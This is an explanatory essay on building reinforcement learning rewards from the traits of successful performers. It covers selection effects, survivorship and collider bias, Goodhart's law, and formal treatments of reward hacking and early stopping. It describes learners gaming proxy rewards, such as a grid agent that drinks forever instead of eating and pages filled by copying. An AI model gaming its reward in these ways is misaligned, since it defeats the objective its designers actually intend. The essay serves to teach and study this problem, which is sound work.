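# Building reward functions from the observed traits of successful performers

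## What does it mean to reward the traits of successful performers?

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A learner, usually a computer program, acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually does more of whatever scored well. One popular way to write the scoring rule is to list what those who already do the job well have in common, then score the learner for showing the same features. Coaches, managers and parents used this method with people long before it was applied to software.

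Suppose a parent wants her son to do well in a mathematics exam in June. That is the *true objective*. Each evening he decides how to spend his time, and the rule he follows, conscious or not, is his *policy*. Because the exam is a long way off, she offers him a pound for every page of notes he writes. Her payment rule is a *reward function*. It gives the learner a score for what he does, and he tries to raise that score. The number of pages is a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for the exam mark she cares about. He can also fill pages by copying out the textbook in large handwriting, which may earn him more money without improving his mark. Researchers call this reward hacking.

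In the formal version the learner tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all its payments over a run and not just the next one:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Designers often forget about the discounted sum, which leads to odd results.

The parent chose pages of notes by guessing, and she might do better by finding out what good pupils do. She observes some successes by asking the teacher about the pupils who came top last year, then extracts the traits they share. Most of them worked through practice problems during the year, lent their homework to classmates, played the violin, and left their revision to the night before the exam. She then pays her son a set amount for each of these traits he shows. Those three steps (observe, extract,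 reward) are the whole design pattern. The resulting reward is usually a weighted sum, r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x measures one trait and each w is the weight the designer gives it.

Each item is a *trait*, meaning any observable feature of a performer or a performance. In other settings, a trait might be passes per attack, the length of an answer or the number of products sold per customer. The *reference policy* is the behaviour that produced the observations, which here is how last year's pupils spent their evenings. Importantly, nobody rewarded those pupils for their traits.

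Rewarding traits is worth the trouble because learning from the final outcome alone is slow. The exam comes once and gives one number for some two hundred evenings, without showing which evenings helped. Other outcomes are rare or expensive to measure. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case, the program with which OpenAI beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. The program took about 20,000 actions per game before it won or lost, whereas a chess game lasts around 80 moves and a game of Go 150. Team members who knew the game therefore listed things that human players generally consider good, such as gathering resources and killing enemies, and rewarded the program for those as well as for winning. Adding intermediate rewards like this to a final goal is called *reward shaping*. In a small side experiment,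 the team removed the extra rewards. To their surprise, the program still learned to beat a simple scripted opponent consistently, but it needed far more practice. The team badly needed the faster learning that the extra rewards provided, because the main training run lasted ten months.

### How designers write their rewards

Rewarding traits goes against the textbook advice, which is to specify in the reward what the learner should achieve and let it work out how. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) starts from that advice and reports a survey of 24 practitioners from the research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities. All had designed a reward function within the past year, and 22 (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error. They wrote a rule, trained a learner on it, looked at the behaviour and changed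 the rule.

The survey also asked where the first draft of the reward came from, and allowed several answers. Thirteen respondents had built in knowledge of how the learner should behave, the closest answer to rewarding traits. Ten had specified a performance objective. Fifteen had relied on intuition about how the learner would learn, and fifteen had used a reward written by someone else. Seven had later caught the learner exploiting a loophole. The proportions are rough because the respondents were a small group of volunteers, though there is little doubt about trial and error, at 22 out of 24.

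To find out how well rewards designed this way work, the same team watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning each design one in an hour-long session. The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner has 200 steps, and the true objective is to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

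Sixteen of the 30 designers (53%) wrote a reward that a learner could follow perfectly and still fail to do the task properly in some layouts of the grid. Most of these failures appeared only when food and water were in opposite corners, so a designer who tested only an easier layout would have missed them. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were sound.

Booth and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to participants ranking the four states by how good each is to be in and choosing numbers to match, which some 83% of them did. One participant gave 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. The learner adds up the rewards from every step, so numbers that look reasonable individually can together favor the wrong behavior. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it collects up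 to 0.3 at every step. If it sets out for the food, it can earn 1 per step by eating, but it gets thirsty after ten steps on average and then loses 1 on nearly every step of the walk back. With the corners far apart, the trip earns less than staying, so the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink until time runs out.

This example illustrates the whole subject on a small scale. Quenched thirst is a trait of successful runs, because a learner can't eat while thirsty. But when quenched thirst earned 0.3 a step, the learner kept its thirst quenched instead of eating. The best reward that an earlier search had found for a version of this task also favours quenched thirst in a hungry learner, but only slightly, giving −0.01 when the learner is not thirsty and −0.05 when it is.

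Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could have learned from the true objective alone. The rewards they settled on also tended to suit one training set-up. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had earlier dropped a reward that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computation, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well learners did the task after training on them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07). These results come from one toy problem, so the percentages should not be generalized far. However, participants had a precisely stated objective, which most real designers lack.

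It is also hard to tell what a reward will do by reading it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Each number looks fair, but a driver who crashes one time in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. The researchers also gave 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty grid, along with an expert's ranking of 12 runs, and asked which reward fitted the expert better. The practitioners picked the reward that trained the better learner 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. The figure rose to 93% when they were also shown a score for how closely each reward's ranking of the runs agreed with the expert's. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true objective, so it contained no mistakes, and a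 human expert's ranking would probably help less. Still, judging whole performances seems to be a good way to check a reward that scores their parts.

### Four reasons why a trait can go with success

Even if the parent gets all her prices right, her list may be wrong, because a trait can accompany success without helping to cause it. Apart from chance, there are four possible reasons a trait accompanies success, and her list contains an example of each.

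- The trait produces success. Pupils who work through practice problems get better at solving problems, and the exam consists of problems.
- Success produces the trait. Classmates want to borrow homework from whoever gets the answers right, so the lending follows from the good marks.
- A third thing produces both. Parents who can afford violin lessons can often afford a mathematics tutor too. The family's money is a *confounder*, something that influences both the trait and success and so makes them move together.
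- The selection of the sample makes them appear together. Say that 100 pupils crammed the night before and 100 worked steadily. Cramming is a gamble: half the crammers scored 90 and half scored 30, while the steady workers all scored 60. Both groups averaged 60. But everyone below 40 then dropped mathematics, and the teacher remembers only those who stayed. Among them the crammers average 90 and the steady workers 60, and every top pupil is a crammer.

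Selection can create a correlation between two things that are otherwise unrelated. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of ear and throat infections. Even if the two are unrelated in the population, patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic who don't have an ear infection are more likely to have a throat infection than those who do, because they came to the clinic for some other reason.

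Epidemiologists meet the same problem whenever they ask whether a habit causes a disease. *Assessing causal relationships using genetic proxies for exposures*, which deals with smoking and drinking, lists confounding, reverse causation and a form of selection called collider bias as the three major threats to a causal conclusion. A reward designer also acts on such a conclusion by rewarding the trait. That is an intervention, because it raises the trait directly and leaves its usual causes unchanged.

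The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, uses notation that distinguishes the two questions. Let A = 1 if a pupil shows the trait, and let Y be the pupil's exam mark. The average mark of pupils who happen to show the trait is E[Y | A = 1]. The average mark if somebody made every pupil show it is E[Yᵃ⁼¹], where the superscript marks a value that the experimenter has set. The book's running example is a heart transplant. The severity of a patient's disease affects both the chance of getting the operation and the chance of dying. If surgeons operate mostly on the sickest patients, transplants can be associated with higher mortality even where they save lives. If the same lottery decides for every patient, severity no longer affects who gets the operation, so it no longer distorts the comparison.

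Watching successful performers gives the designer the first quantity, but the reward needs the second. The teacher's records show 90 for cramming against 60 for steady work, but if the whole class crammed, its average would also be 60, and half the class would fail. If the parent pays her son to lend out his homework, he lends more of it and his marks don't change. If she pays him to play the violin, he practices more but still has no tutor. These payments can also do harm, because an evening spent on the violin is not spent on practice problems. Only paying for practice problems could raise his mark, because doing them is the only one of these traits that itself improves marks.

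Even that is only a minimum requirement. In the grid example, quenched thirst passed the test as a reward, but the learner still never ate. Similarly, a boy paid a fixed fee per problem may well choose the easiest ones in the book.

### Traits, goals and actions

The parent could instead have asked what last year's top pupils were trying to achieve. A pupil who skips the exercises she can already do and keeps returning to the ones she can't is apparently trying to understand the material rather than fill an exercise book, so the parent could reward her son for progress towards understanding it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the designer does this computationally, inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour and assuming that the expert is pursuing it. The parent could also skip rewards and have her son do each evening what a top pupil would do in his place. The equivalent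 for programs is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each situation and so repeat it. Six of the 24 practitioners in the survey had used inverse reinforcement learning or another method based on demonstrations for their first draft.

How much freedom the learner has depends on what the designer takes from the expert. A reward for traits specifies what counts but lets the learner accumulate it in any way it can find, including ways no expert would use. An inferred goal also leaves the learner free to choose its methods, but it depends entirely on the designer having understood the expert correctly. A copied policy stays close to what the expert did, including any pointless habits. For example, a boy who copies how a top pupil spends his evenings will take up the violin too, but will play only for as long as that pupil does, whereas a boy whose mother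 pays him for each hour he plays has no reason to stop.

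## Can you learn what makes winners win by studying only winners?

You usually can't, because a list of traits that winners share doesn't show how many losers had them too. Jerker Denrell, an organisations researcher then teaching at Stanford, gave his students the example that all successful executives brush their teeth (Krakovsky, 2004). Nobody would reward toothbrushing, because everyone knows that unsuccessful executives do it too. With less familiar traits, such as persistence or a focus on one product, nobody knows whether unsuccessful executives share them without checking.

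A *selection effect* is a pattern in the data that comes from which cases somebody kept rather than from how the cases work. Cramming looked good in the exam example because the teacher remembered only the pupils who had stayed in the subject.

### Missing failures

*Survivorship bias* is the selection effect that arises when failures are missing from the data. The classic example comes from the Second World War. Returning bombers had more hits on some parts than on others, and military staff wanted to reinforce the parts with the most hits. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended protecting the parts with the fewest. As Denrell tells the story in a 2005 article, quoted in the blog post *How Wrong Can You Get?* (2006), Wald saw that the data covered only the planes that had come back, and that a hit in a critical place made a plane less likely to return. Hits elsewhere were a shared trait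 of successful planes only because a plane could survive them.

People reward risk, but in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Denrell argued that risky practices can look good among existing organisations even if they make no difference across all the organisations that ever tried them. Krakovsky reports that Denrell got the idea in a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would require the same qualities.

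Studying only winners can make a trait seem to improve performance even when it doesn't raise the average score. Suppose that out of 100,000 performers, 90,000 are cautious and 10,000 take risks. Both groups' scores are normally distributed with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for cautious performers and 2 for risk-takers. A risk-taker has a 6.7% chance of scoring above +3, compared with 0.13% for a cautious performer, so about 670 risk-takers and 120 cautious performers score that high. Risk-takers are therefore 10% of the population but about 85% of the winners. They are also about 85% of the performers who score below −3, whom a study of winners would leave out.

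A stricter definition of "winner" doesn't help. Risk-takers make up 18% of those above +1, 44% of those above +2 and 99% of those above +4. Risk-taking can look helpful even when it lowers average performance. If risk-takers averaged −0.5 instead of 0, they would still be 77% of those above +3.

Studying every firm in an industry doesn't help either if the failures have already gone. Suppose everyone who scores below −1 goes out of business. The remaining cautious performers then average 0.29 and the remaining risk-takers 1.02, so even a careful survey of all existing firms would make risk-taking look beneficial. Denrell expected the same distortion to make firms that put all their resources into one thing look better than firms that spread them, and uninformed practices look better than informed ones.

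If a designer uses this evidence to reward a learner for taking risks, the learner's scores will spread out but their average will stay the same. Whether that matters depends on the true objective. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a model that the organisation theorist James March published in 1991, in which many firms compete for first place. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the most variable performance, whatever its average. So a designer who cares only about coming first among thousands may be right to reward risk, but probably not one who has to bear the losses when the learner fails.

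The solution is to include the failures and calculate what share of everyone who took the risk succeeded, and how they all did on average. In the example, neither group does better on average, since both average 0. In practice, failed companies close or change course, and their records disappear. Even with good records, people tend to call a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't, as Denrell told Krakovsky. It is safer to have someone record the traits before they know the outcome.

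### Small schools

Complete records are no use to someone who reads only the top of the ranking. Howard Wainer, a statistician, describes an expensive case. In the late 1990s the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation began paying for small schools across the United States, and part of the argument for them was that small schools were unusually common among the best performers. For Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, this was a mistake about averages. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n pupils has a standard deviation of

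σ / √n

If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, chance alone moves the average of a 25-pupil school by about 20 points and that of a 400-pupil school by about 5. Small schools are like the risk-takers because their results vary more in both directions.

Wainer and Harris Zwerling examined reading scores for ten- and eleven-year-olds at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The smallest 3% of schools made up six of the top 50, four times their share, but also nine of the bottom 50. Across all the schools, size made no apparent difference to the average score. Among pupils near the end of high school, larger schools did better, perhaps because they could offer more subjects and specialised teachers. One high school near Seattle used a grant of almost a million dollars to split its 1,800 pupils into five schools, and pupils complained that they were left with one English teacher and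 one mathematics teacher.

How much the mistake cost is harder to say, because the published totals cover different things. Wainer cites about $1.7 billion in grants by 2001 for education projects of all kinds. In *2009 Annual Letter*, Gates (2009) reports over $2 billion for improving high schools, with smaller size as one of several changes. In *Can Small High Schools of Choice Improve Educational Prospects for Disadvantaged Students?*, Bloom and Unterman (2014) give the narrowest figure, roughly $647 million by 2005 for the foundation's small-school grants. Gates wrote that many of the small schools had not significantly improved achievement, especially those that had not changed things like the curriculum or the principal's power to choose teachers.

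However, some small schools did work, and the evidence for them is much better than a ranking. Between 2002 and 2008, New York City opened over a hundred small high schools that did not select by ability. When one had more applicants than places, the city's assignment system chose at random among applicants with equal priority. Bloom and Unterman used these lotteries, with 12,130 participants, to compare similar pupils who did and did not get in. The schools raised graduation rates by 9.5 percentage points. Only oversubscribed schools hold lotteries, so this evidence has a selection effect too, but probably a mild one. MDRC's *Sustained Positive Effects on Graduation Rates* says the research group's first report on the lotteries covered 105 of the 123 schools.

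That still doesn't show that small size is a trait to reward. The New York schools also had new principals and teachers, outside partners, and founders who had won a competition with their plans, and the lotteries measured the combined effect. A foundation that paid existing schools simply to be small would get only the size, which by Gates's account did little by itself.

### Traits that seem to rule each other out

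Selection can also distort how the traits of winners relate to one another. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* uses the example of a university that admits people with high academic ability, high sporting ability or both. Suppose that a fifth of 1,000 applicants are strong academically, a fifth are strong at sport, and the two strengths are unrelated. Then 40 applicants have both strengths, 160 are only academic, 160 are only sporting and 640 have neither. The university admits the 360 with at least one strength.

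Among all applicants, 20% of both athletes and non-athletes are academically strong. Among those admitted, the share is still 20% for athletes (40 out of 200), but all 160 non-athletes are academically strong because that was the only way they could get in. Someone who studied only the admitted students would find a correlation of −0.8 between athletic and academic ability, and might conclude that playing sport harms academic performance.

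This is *collider bias*, a false link between two traits that appears when someone studies only cases selected on both, or on a result of both. The "collider" is what both traits influence, in this case admission. The ear, nose and throat clinic was another example. *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* applies the idea to film stars, who need talent or good looks to become famous. A dispute over whether promising young athletes should specialise early depends partly on the same effect.

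A reward designer risks giving a trait a weight with the wrong sign. Someone who wants good scholars and fits the weights in r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … to the students on campus will give sport a negative weight, so the learner will lose points for something harmless. The usual precaution of adjusting for every available variable can make this worse. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that an analyst can be misled by failing to adjust for a confounder or by adjusting for a collider.

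To fix this, the designer needs data on the rejected applicants, or at least a random sample of them. Knowing the admission rule is sometimes enough, because the designer can give more weight to the kinds of people who rarely get in. That wouldn't work here, because applicants with neither strength never got in, so there are none to weight.

### Luck at the very top

Winners may also not be the most able performers. Most people accept that the person at the top was lucky, but they can still defend copying that person because the winner is, on average, better than the runner-up. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, which Denrell and Chengwei Liu published in 2012, shows when that defence fails.

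The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains two models. In the first, each performer has a fixed level of skill, usually near the average, and goes through a series of trials. Both skill and earlier results affect the chance of success in each trial, so an early success makes later ones more likely. Without this carry-over, the average skill of performers rises in a straight line with their number of successes. With a strong carry-over, the line bends at the ends. The performers with the most successes have lower average skill than those with somewhat fewer, and the worst performers are not the least skilled. The second model replaces the carry-over with random noise and gets similar results when the noise is large.

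A simple example makes the reversal easy to check. Each player plays ten rounds. Half the players are good and win a round 70% of the time, and half are average and win 50% of the time. For half the players of each kind, the rounds are independent. For the rest, the result of the first round holds for all ten, as when one hit record secures every later booking.

| Wins out of 10 | Share of players with this score who are good |
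|---|---|
| 6 | 49% |
| 7 | 69% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 9 | 93% |
| 10 | 59% |

From one to nine wins, a better record means a better player. But even a good player has only about a 3% chance of winning ten separate rounds, while a player whose first result repeats needs to win only once. About 98% of perfect records belong to players whose first result repeated, so a perfect record is mostly evidence of repetition and tells us little about skill. The same thing happens at the bottom, where 37% of players with no wins are good, compared with 1% of those with one win. According to *A normative theory of luck*, this pattern in general requires performers to differ more in how strongly luck builds on itself than in merit.

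There is some evidence of this outside the models. *A normative theory of luck* cites Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard singles chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged only about 40th to 45th place with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the highest predicted placing for their next single. This is striking because one would expect the fame from a top-20 hit to help the next record. However, the result is about chart positions, and nobody measured the musicians' ability separately.

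Marc Keuschnigg and two colleagues did have a separate measure of ability in their 2023 study of tens of thousands of Swedish men, because military service had required a test. They compared the scores with the men's earnings at around age forty. According to the *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* post, ability rose with pay through the middle of the range, levelled off above about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000) and dipped slightly at the very top. The plateau is more convincing than the dip. Family background may explain part of the plateau, and the test did not cover motivation or social skills, which may matter more at that level. Still, someone looking for clever people to learn from would gain nothing by picking the highest earners.

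Copying the second best is not always the answer, because the reversal can occur below the top. Denrell and Liu show in *The Outcome-Quality Dip* that if buyers care about popularity as well as quality, a product with a larger market share can have lower expected quality than one with a smaller share. *A normative theory of luck* reports a dip of this kind in the middle of the range. In an exploratory survey of academics, among moderately highly cited papers, those with more citations sometimes received fewer votes for impact, particularly in management.

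### When selection goes on for longer

A designer might try to exclude lucky firms by studying only those that have survived many rounds of competition. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) uses a simulated industry of 50 firms to test whether firms that have survived a hundred rounds are better than firms that have survived twenty. Each firm has either high skill (worth 1) or low skill (worth 0), with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus a random term for luck. A firm's skill and luck stay fixed for as long as it survives. In every period, the worst-performing 10% of firms leave and new ones replace them.

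The share of skilled firms rises over time when luck follows a normal distribution. If luck instead follows a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme luck is rare but still occurs, the share rises at first and then falls almost to its initial 50%, so firms that have lasted 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have lasted 20.

Firms must clear a higher and higher bar to survive for long, and whether this makes the survivors more likely to be skilled depends on how luck is distributed. If luck is normally distributed, 50% of skilled firms and 16% of unskilled ones clear a bar of 1, so 76% of the firms above it are skilled. At a bar of 3, the figure rises to 94%, because an unskilled firm would need extremely rare luck to clear it. Under the long-tailed distribution that Denrell and colleagues used, 67% of the firms above a bar of 1 are skilled. At a bar of 10, the figure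 falls to 53%, because any firm needs so much luck to get that far that one extra point of skill hardly matters.

The result depends on luck that lasts. When Denrell and colleagues drew new luck for every firm in every period, the share of skilled firms rose steadily under both distributions. Surviving twenty periods then meant passing twenty separate tests, instead of the single test a firm faces when its luck is permanent. The problem also appeared when performance changed over time, with each period's luck adding to the luck of all earlier periods, provided that enough firms left each time.

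### When winners are worth studying

All this leaves plenty of cases in which the best performers really are the best. If skill and luck both follow normal distributions, and luck is equally variable for everyone, a higher score always means higher expected skill. The designer only has to shrink the score towards the average, a correction that Wainer calls Kelley's equation. With the average at 0 and the variance of skill at 1, it is

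expected skill = average score × n / (n + σ²)

where n is the number of independent measurements and σ² is the variance of luck in each one. If σ² is 4, someone who scores +3 in a single contest has an expected skill of only +0.6. Someone who averages +3 over sixteen contests has an expected skill of +2.4, and is probably worth watching closely.

Repeated measurements of a performer's success have to be independent. A chess player starts each game with the pieces back in place, so a long record is strong evidence of skill. Ten good years at a company that dominated its market from the beginning may be closer to one measurement than to ten. Business bestsellers about great companies often rest on records like that. With a program, a designer can often run the same policy again from the same starting point, with different chance events, to check whether a successful run was a fluke.

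Winners can also differ from losers without differing much from one another. If every round of promotion selects for the same skill, the people who reach the top are all good at it, and the remaining differences in their careers are mostly due to chance. March found something like this among Wisconsin school superintendents, whose chances of promotion or dismissal did not vary noticeably from person to person. Comparing them with each other could therefore show very little about what the job required, though a comparison with people who never became superintendents might have revealed it.

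Even after choosing the right performers to study, a designer has to work out which of their traits matter, and asking them may not help much. In the experiments reported in *Tips From the Top*, 8,693 adults played a game after receiving advice from earlier players. The best players gave more advice than the others, and the people who received it believed it had helped them more, but it was no more effective than the other players' advice.

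## Why does a trait stop predicting success once it is rewarded?

Suppose a designer avoids all these mistakes. She has records of everyone who tried, including those who failed, and the trait correlates with success. The correlation can still disappear when she rewards a learner for the trait, because nobody was rewarding the people in her records for it.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Goodhart's law* is better known in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

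The law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort them into four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- *Regressional*: no trait tracks the goal perfectly, so whoever picks the highest scorers also picks the largest errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: optimisation pushes the trait to values beyond any in the records, where its relationship to the goal may be different. A rule relating wind speed to height, for instance, stops working above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.
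- *Causal*: the designer changes the trait without changing whatever connected it to the goal. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, rewarding length will produce longer answers that are no better, an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).
- *Adversarial*: someone with other goals exploits the measure. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them.

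The regressional kind is the mildest, and Kelley's equation corrects it. Its severity depends on the errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that which version applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. Long-tailed luck caused the same problem in the simulated industry of 50 firms.

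### Working and copying

The causal and adversarial mechanisms involve somebody changing things, and a small example shows how much damage that can do. Return to the parent who pays for pages of notes. Let x be the pages her son fills by working things out and y the pages he fills by copying the textbook. Only the working teaches him anything, so the true value is V = x, but she pays for the total, T = x + y. Both are counts above or below the average for last year's class, so an average pupil scores zero on each. In that class x and y were independent, with variances of 4 and 1. The correlation between the trait and the true value was therefore

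4 / (√4 × √5) = 0.89

Few designers will find a trait that good. Suppose the boy now has ten extra hours, and in each hour he can write one page of working or copy three pages. If he works, he reaches T = 10 and V = 10. If he copies, he reaches T = 30 and V = 0. His mother pays by the page, so he copies. A line fitted to last year's records would have predicted V = 0.8 × 30 = 24.

The prediction already fails after one hour of copying, so the failure doesn't depend on T being as high as 30, which is more than 13 standard deviations above the class average. One hour of copying gives T = 3, a total that about one pupil in eleven exceeded last year. Pupils with that total had an average V of 2.4, but the boy's V is 0. He increased copying, a cause of T that varied little before T was rewarded. Manheim and Garrabrant name this pattern after the cobras.

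According to *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Sloof and van Praag, 2014), the economist George Baker argued in 2002 that a measure is good if effort changes it in the same way as it changes the goal. Designers usually check only whether the levels of the measure and the goal are correlated, which is a separate matter. The correlation of 0.89 describes how last year's pupils happened to spend their time, and it doesn't measure how hard the trait is to copy.

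A trait that correlates weakly with success in the records can be far better to reward than one that correlates strongly. If last year's pupils had hardly copied at all, so that y had a variance of 0.01, the correlation would have been 0.999, but the boy would still have ended at T = 30 and V = 0. Suppose instead that T is x plus luck with a variance of 36, which effort cannot change. The correlation is then only 0.32, but the boy can raise T only by working, so ten hours give V = 10.

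Gibbons (2001) gives a business example in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. A company's accounting earnings and share price may move together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only managers' short-run actions, so a manager paid according to earnings has a reason to neglect everything else.

Gibbons also sets out a simple model, close to Baker's, that gives the right size of bonus. A worker chooses two kinds of effort, a₁ and a₂, each of which costs him half its square. The value to the employer is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measure is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, plus some noise in both. The best bonus per unit of the measure is

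b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) cos θ

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists of effects, drawn as arrows, and θ is the angle between them. The noise drops out altogether, because the model assumes that nobody minds risk. For working and copying, f is (1, 0) and g is (1, 3). The arrows are 72 degrees apart, and the best bonus is 0.1. A designer who took her weight from last year's records would have set it at 0.8. Even at 0.1 the scheme yields only a tenth of the net benefit that paying directly for x would bring, because most of the boy's effort still goes into copying.

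The effects of effort are much harder to observe than correlations. An experiment that changes what people do can reveal these effects in advance. Without one, the designer may discover them only afterwards, when the correlation falls. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, proposed a test based on that fall, which checks whether a measure's association with the organisation's true goal weakens once the measure affects people's pay. They applied the test to American agencies that ran a government job-training programme and, according to Sloof and van Praag, found weak support for distortion.

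Sloof and van Praag ran the same test on company executives, using a version of Economic Value Added, which is a firm's profit after tax minus a charge for the capital it uses. Many firms based executive bonuses on this measure in the mid-1990s, partly because people thought it was hard to distort. The average correlation between yearly changes in the measure and shareholders' returns was 0.295 in the eight years before a firm adopted it for bonuses and 0.070 in the eight years after. Among 34 firms that never adopted it, which were of similar size and in the same industries, the correlation rose from 0.012 to 0.104.

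Part of that fall is a selection effect. Firms were more likely to adopt the measure if it had recently tracked their returns well, and for some of them that was luck. Sloof and van Praag therefore also compared adopters with firms that had started from a similar correlation. The correlation fell from 0.232 to 0.006 among adopters and from 0.236 to 0.173 among the others. With ten-year periods instead of eight, the gap between the groups was smaller and could have been due to chance. The result is decent evidence that executives' behaviour weakened the link, but it doesn't show by how much. Sloof and van Praag also point out that every realistic alternative to the measure may be worse.

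### How the true objective rises and then falls

Designers often report that a proxy reward works well for a while and then stops working. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with geometry. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These coordinates are the policy's *occupancy measure*. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. Each reward function has one direction in which the return rises fastest, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true objective's measures how far apart the two are. When the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

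The ten hours of homework have the same geometry in two dimensions. The combinations the boy can reach, those with x + y/3 no greater than 10, form a triangle. V rises fastest straight along the x axis, and T rises fastest along the diagonal, 45 degrees away. Suppose he improves by small steps, as many learning programs do, always in the direction that raises T fastest for the distance moved, rather than comparing how much an hour of each activity adds to T. He starts by adding working and copying in equal amounts, and both T and V rise until he runs out of hours at x = 7.5 and y = 7.5, where T is 15 and V is 7.5. He can then raise T further only by sliding along the edge of the triangle, giving up one page of working for three of copying. By the time T reaches 30, V is back at 0.

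While the learner is away from any boundary, following a proxy at less than 90 degrees to the true objective generally improves both. At each boundary the learner has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true objective. With more training, it turns more often and more sharply.

To measure how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial tasks, such as grids, branching trees and random networks of situations. For each task they drew a true reward at random and made proxies by mixing it with another random reward in varying proportions. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That percentage depends heavily on how the proxies were made, so it isn't an estimate for rewards that people write. Still, the result shows that the fall can happen without a careless designer or an especially clever learner. The fall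 was milder for learners that gave little weight to later rewards.

Their remedy is to stop training early. The designer states the largest angle θ she thinks could separate her proxy from the true objective. Training stops as soon as the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the homework example, the arrow's length is √2, so a θ of 45 degrees gives a threshold of 1. The boy gains 1.41 of proxy reward per unit of distance along the diagonal but only 0.63 along the edge, so the rule stops him at the corner, where V is 7.5.

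When the angle was right, the rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of task. Because the rule has to be safe for every true objective within the angle, it often stops while the actual one would have kept improving. The designer also has to know θ. If the parent had guessed 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.48 and her son would have slid all the way down to V = 0. In a large task, the occupancy measure is also hard to estimate.

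### Staying close to the reference policy

By watching successful performers, the designer learned that the trait is correlated with success when people behave as those performers did. The early-stopping rule doesn't use this information, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base both a definition and a remedy on it in *Correlated Proxies*.

Reward hacking has been hard to define. An earlier attempt asked which proxy rewards are safe however hard a learner optimises them, and found that essentially only multiples of the true reward qualify. On the other hand, a definition has to exclude rewards that were never any good, since nobody is surprised when optimising nonsense produces nonsense. Laidlaw and colleagues settle both matters by reference to how people or programs already behave. Write R for the true reward, P for the proxy reward, π₀ for the reference policy and J(π, R) for the average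 discounted reward that a policy π earns under R. Then P is a *correlated proxy* if

E₀[ (P − J(π₀, P)) / σ_P × (R − J(π₀, R)) / σ_R ] = ρ, with ρ > 0

Here E₀ is the average over situations and actions under the reference policy, and σ_P and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. ρ is therefore the ordinary correlation between P and R. Under this definition, P and R can differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches.

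*Reward hacking* then occurs when a policy π optimised for such a proxy does worse than the reference policy did:

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R)

The threshold is lenient. The boy who copies for ten hours ends at V = 0, the class average, so by this definition he has wasted his time but has not hacked the reward. If copying had also displaced some of his usual work, his V would have fallen below 0 and he would have counted as hacking it.

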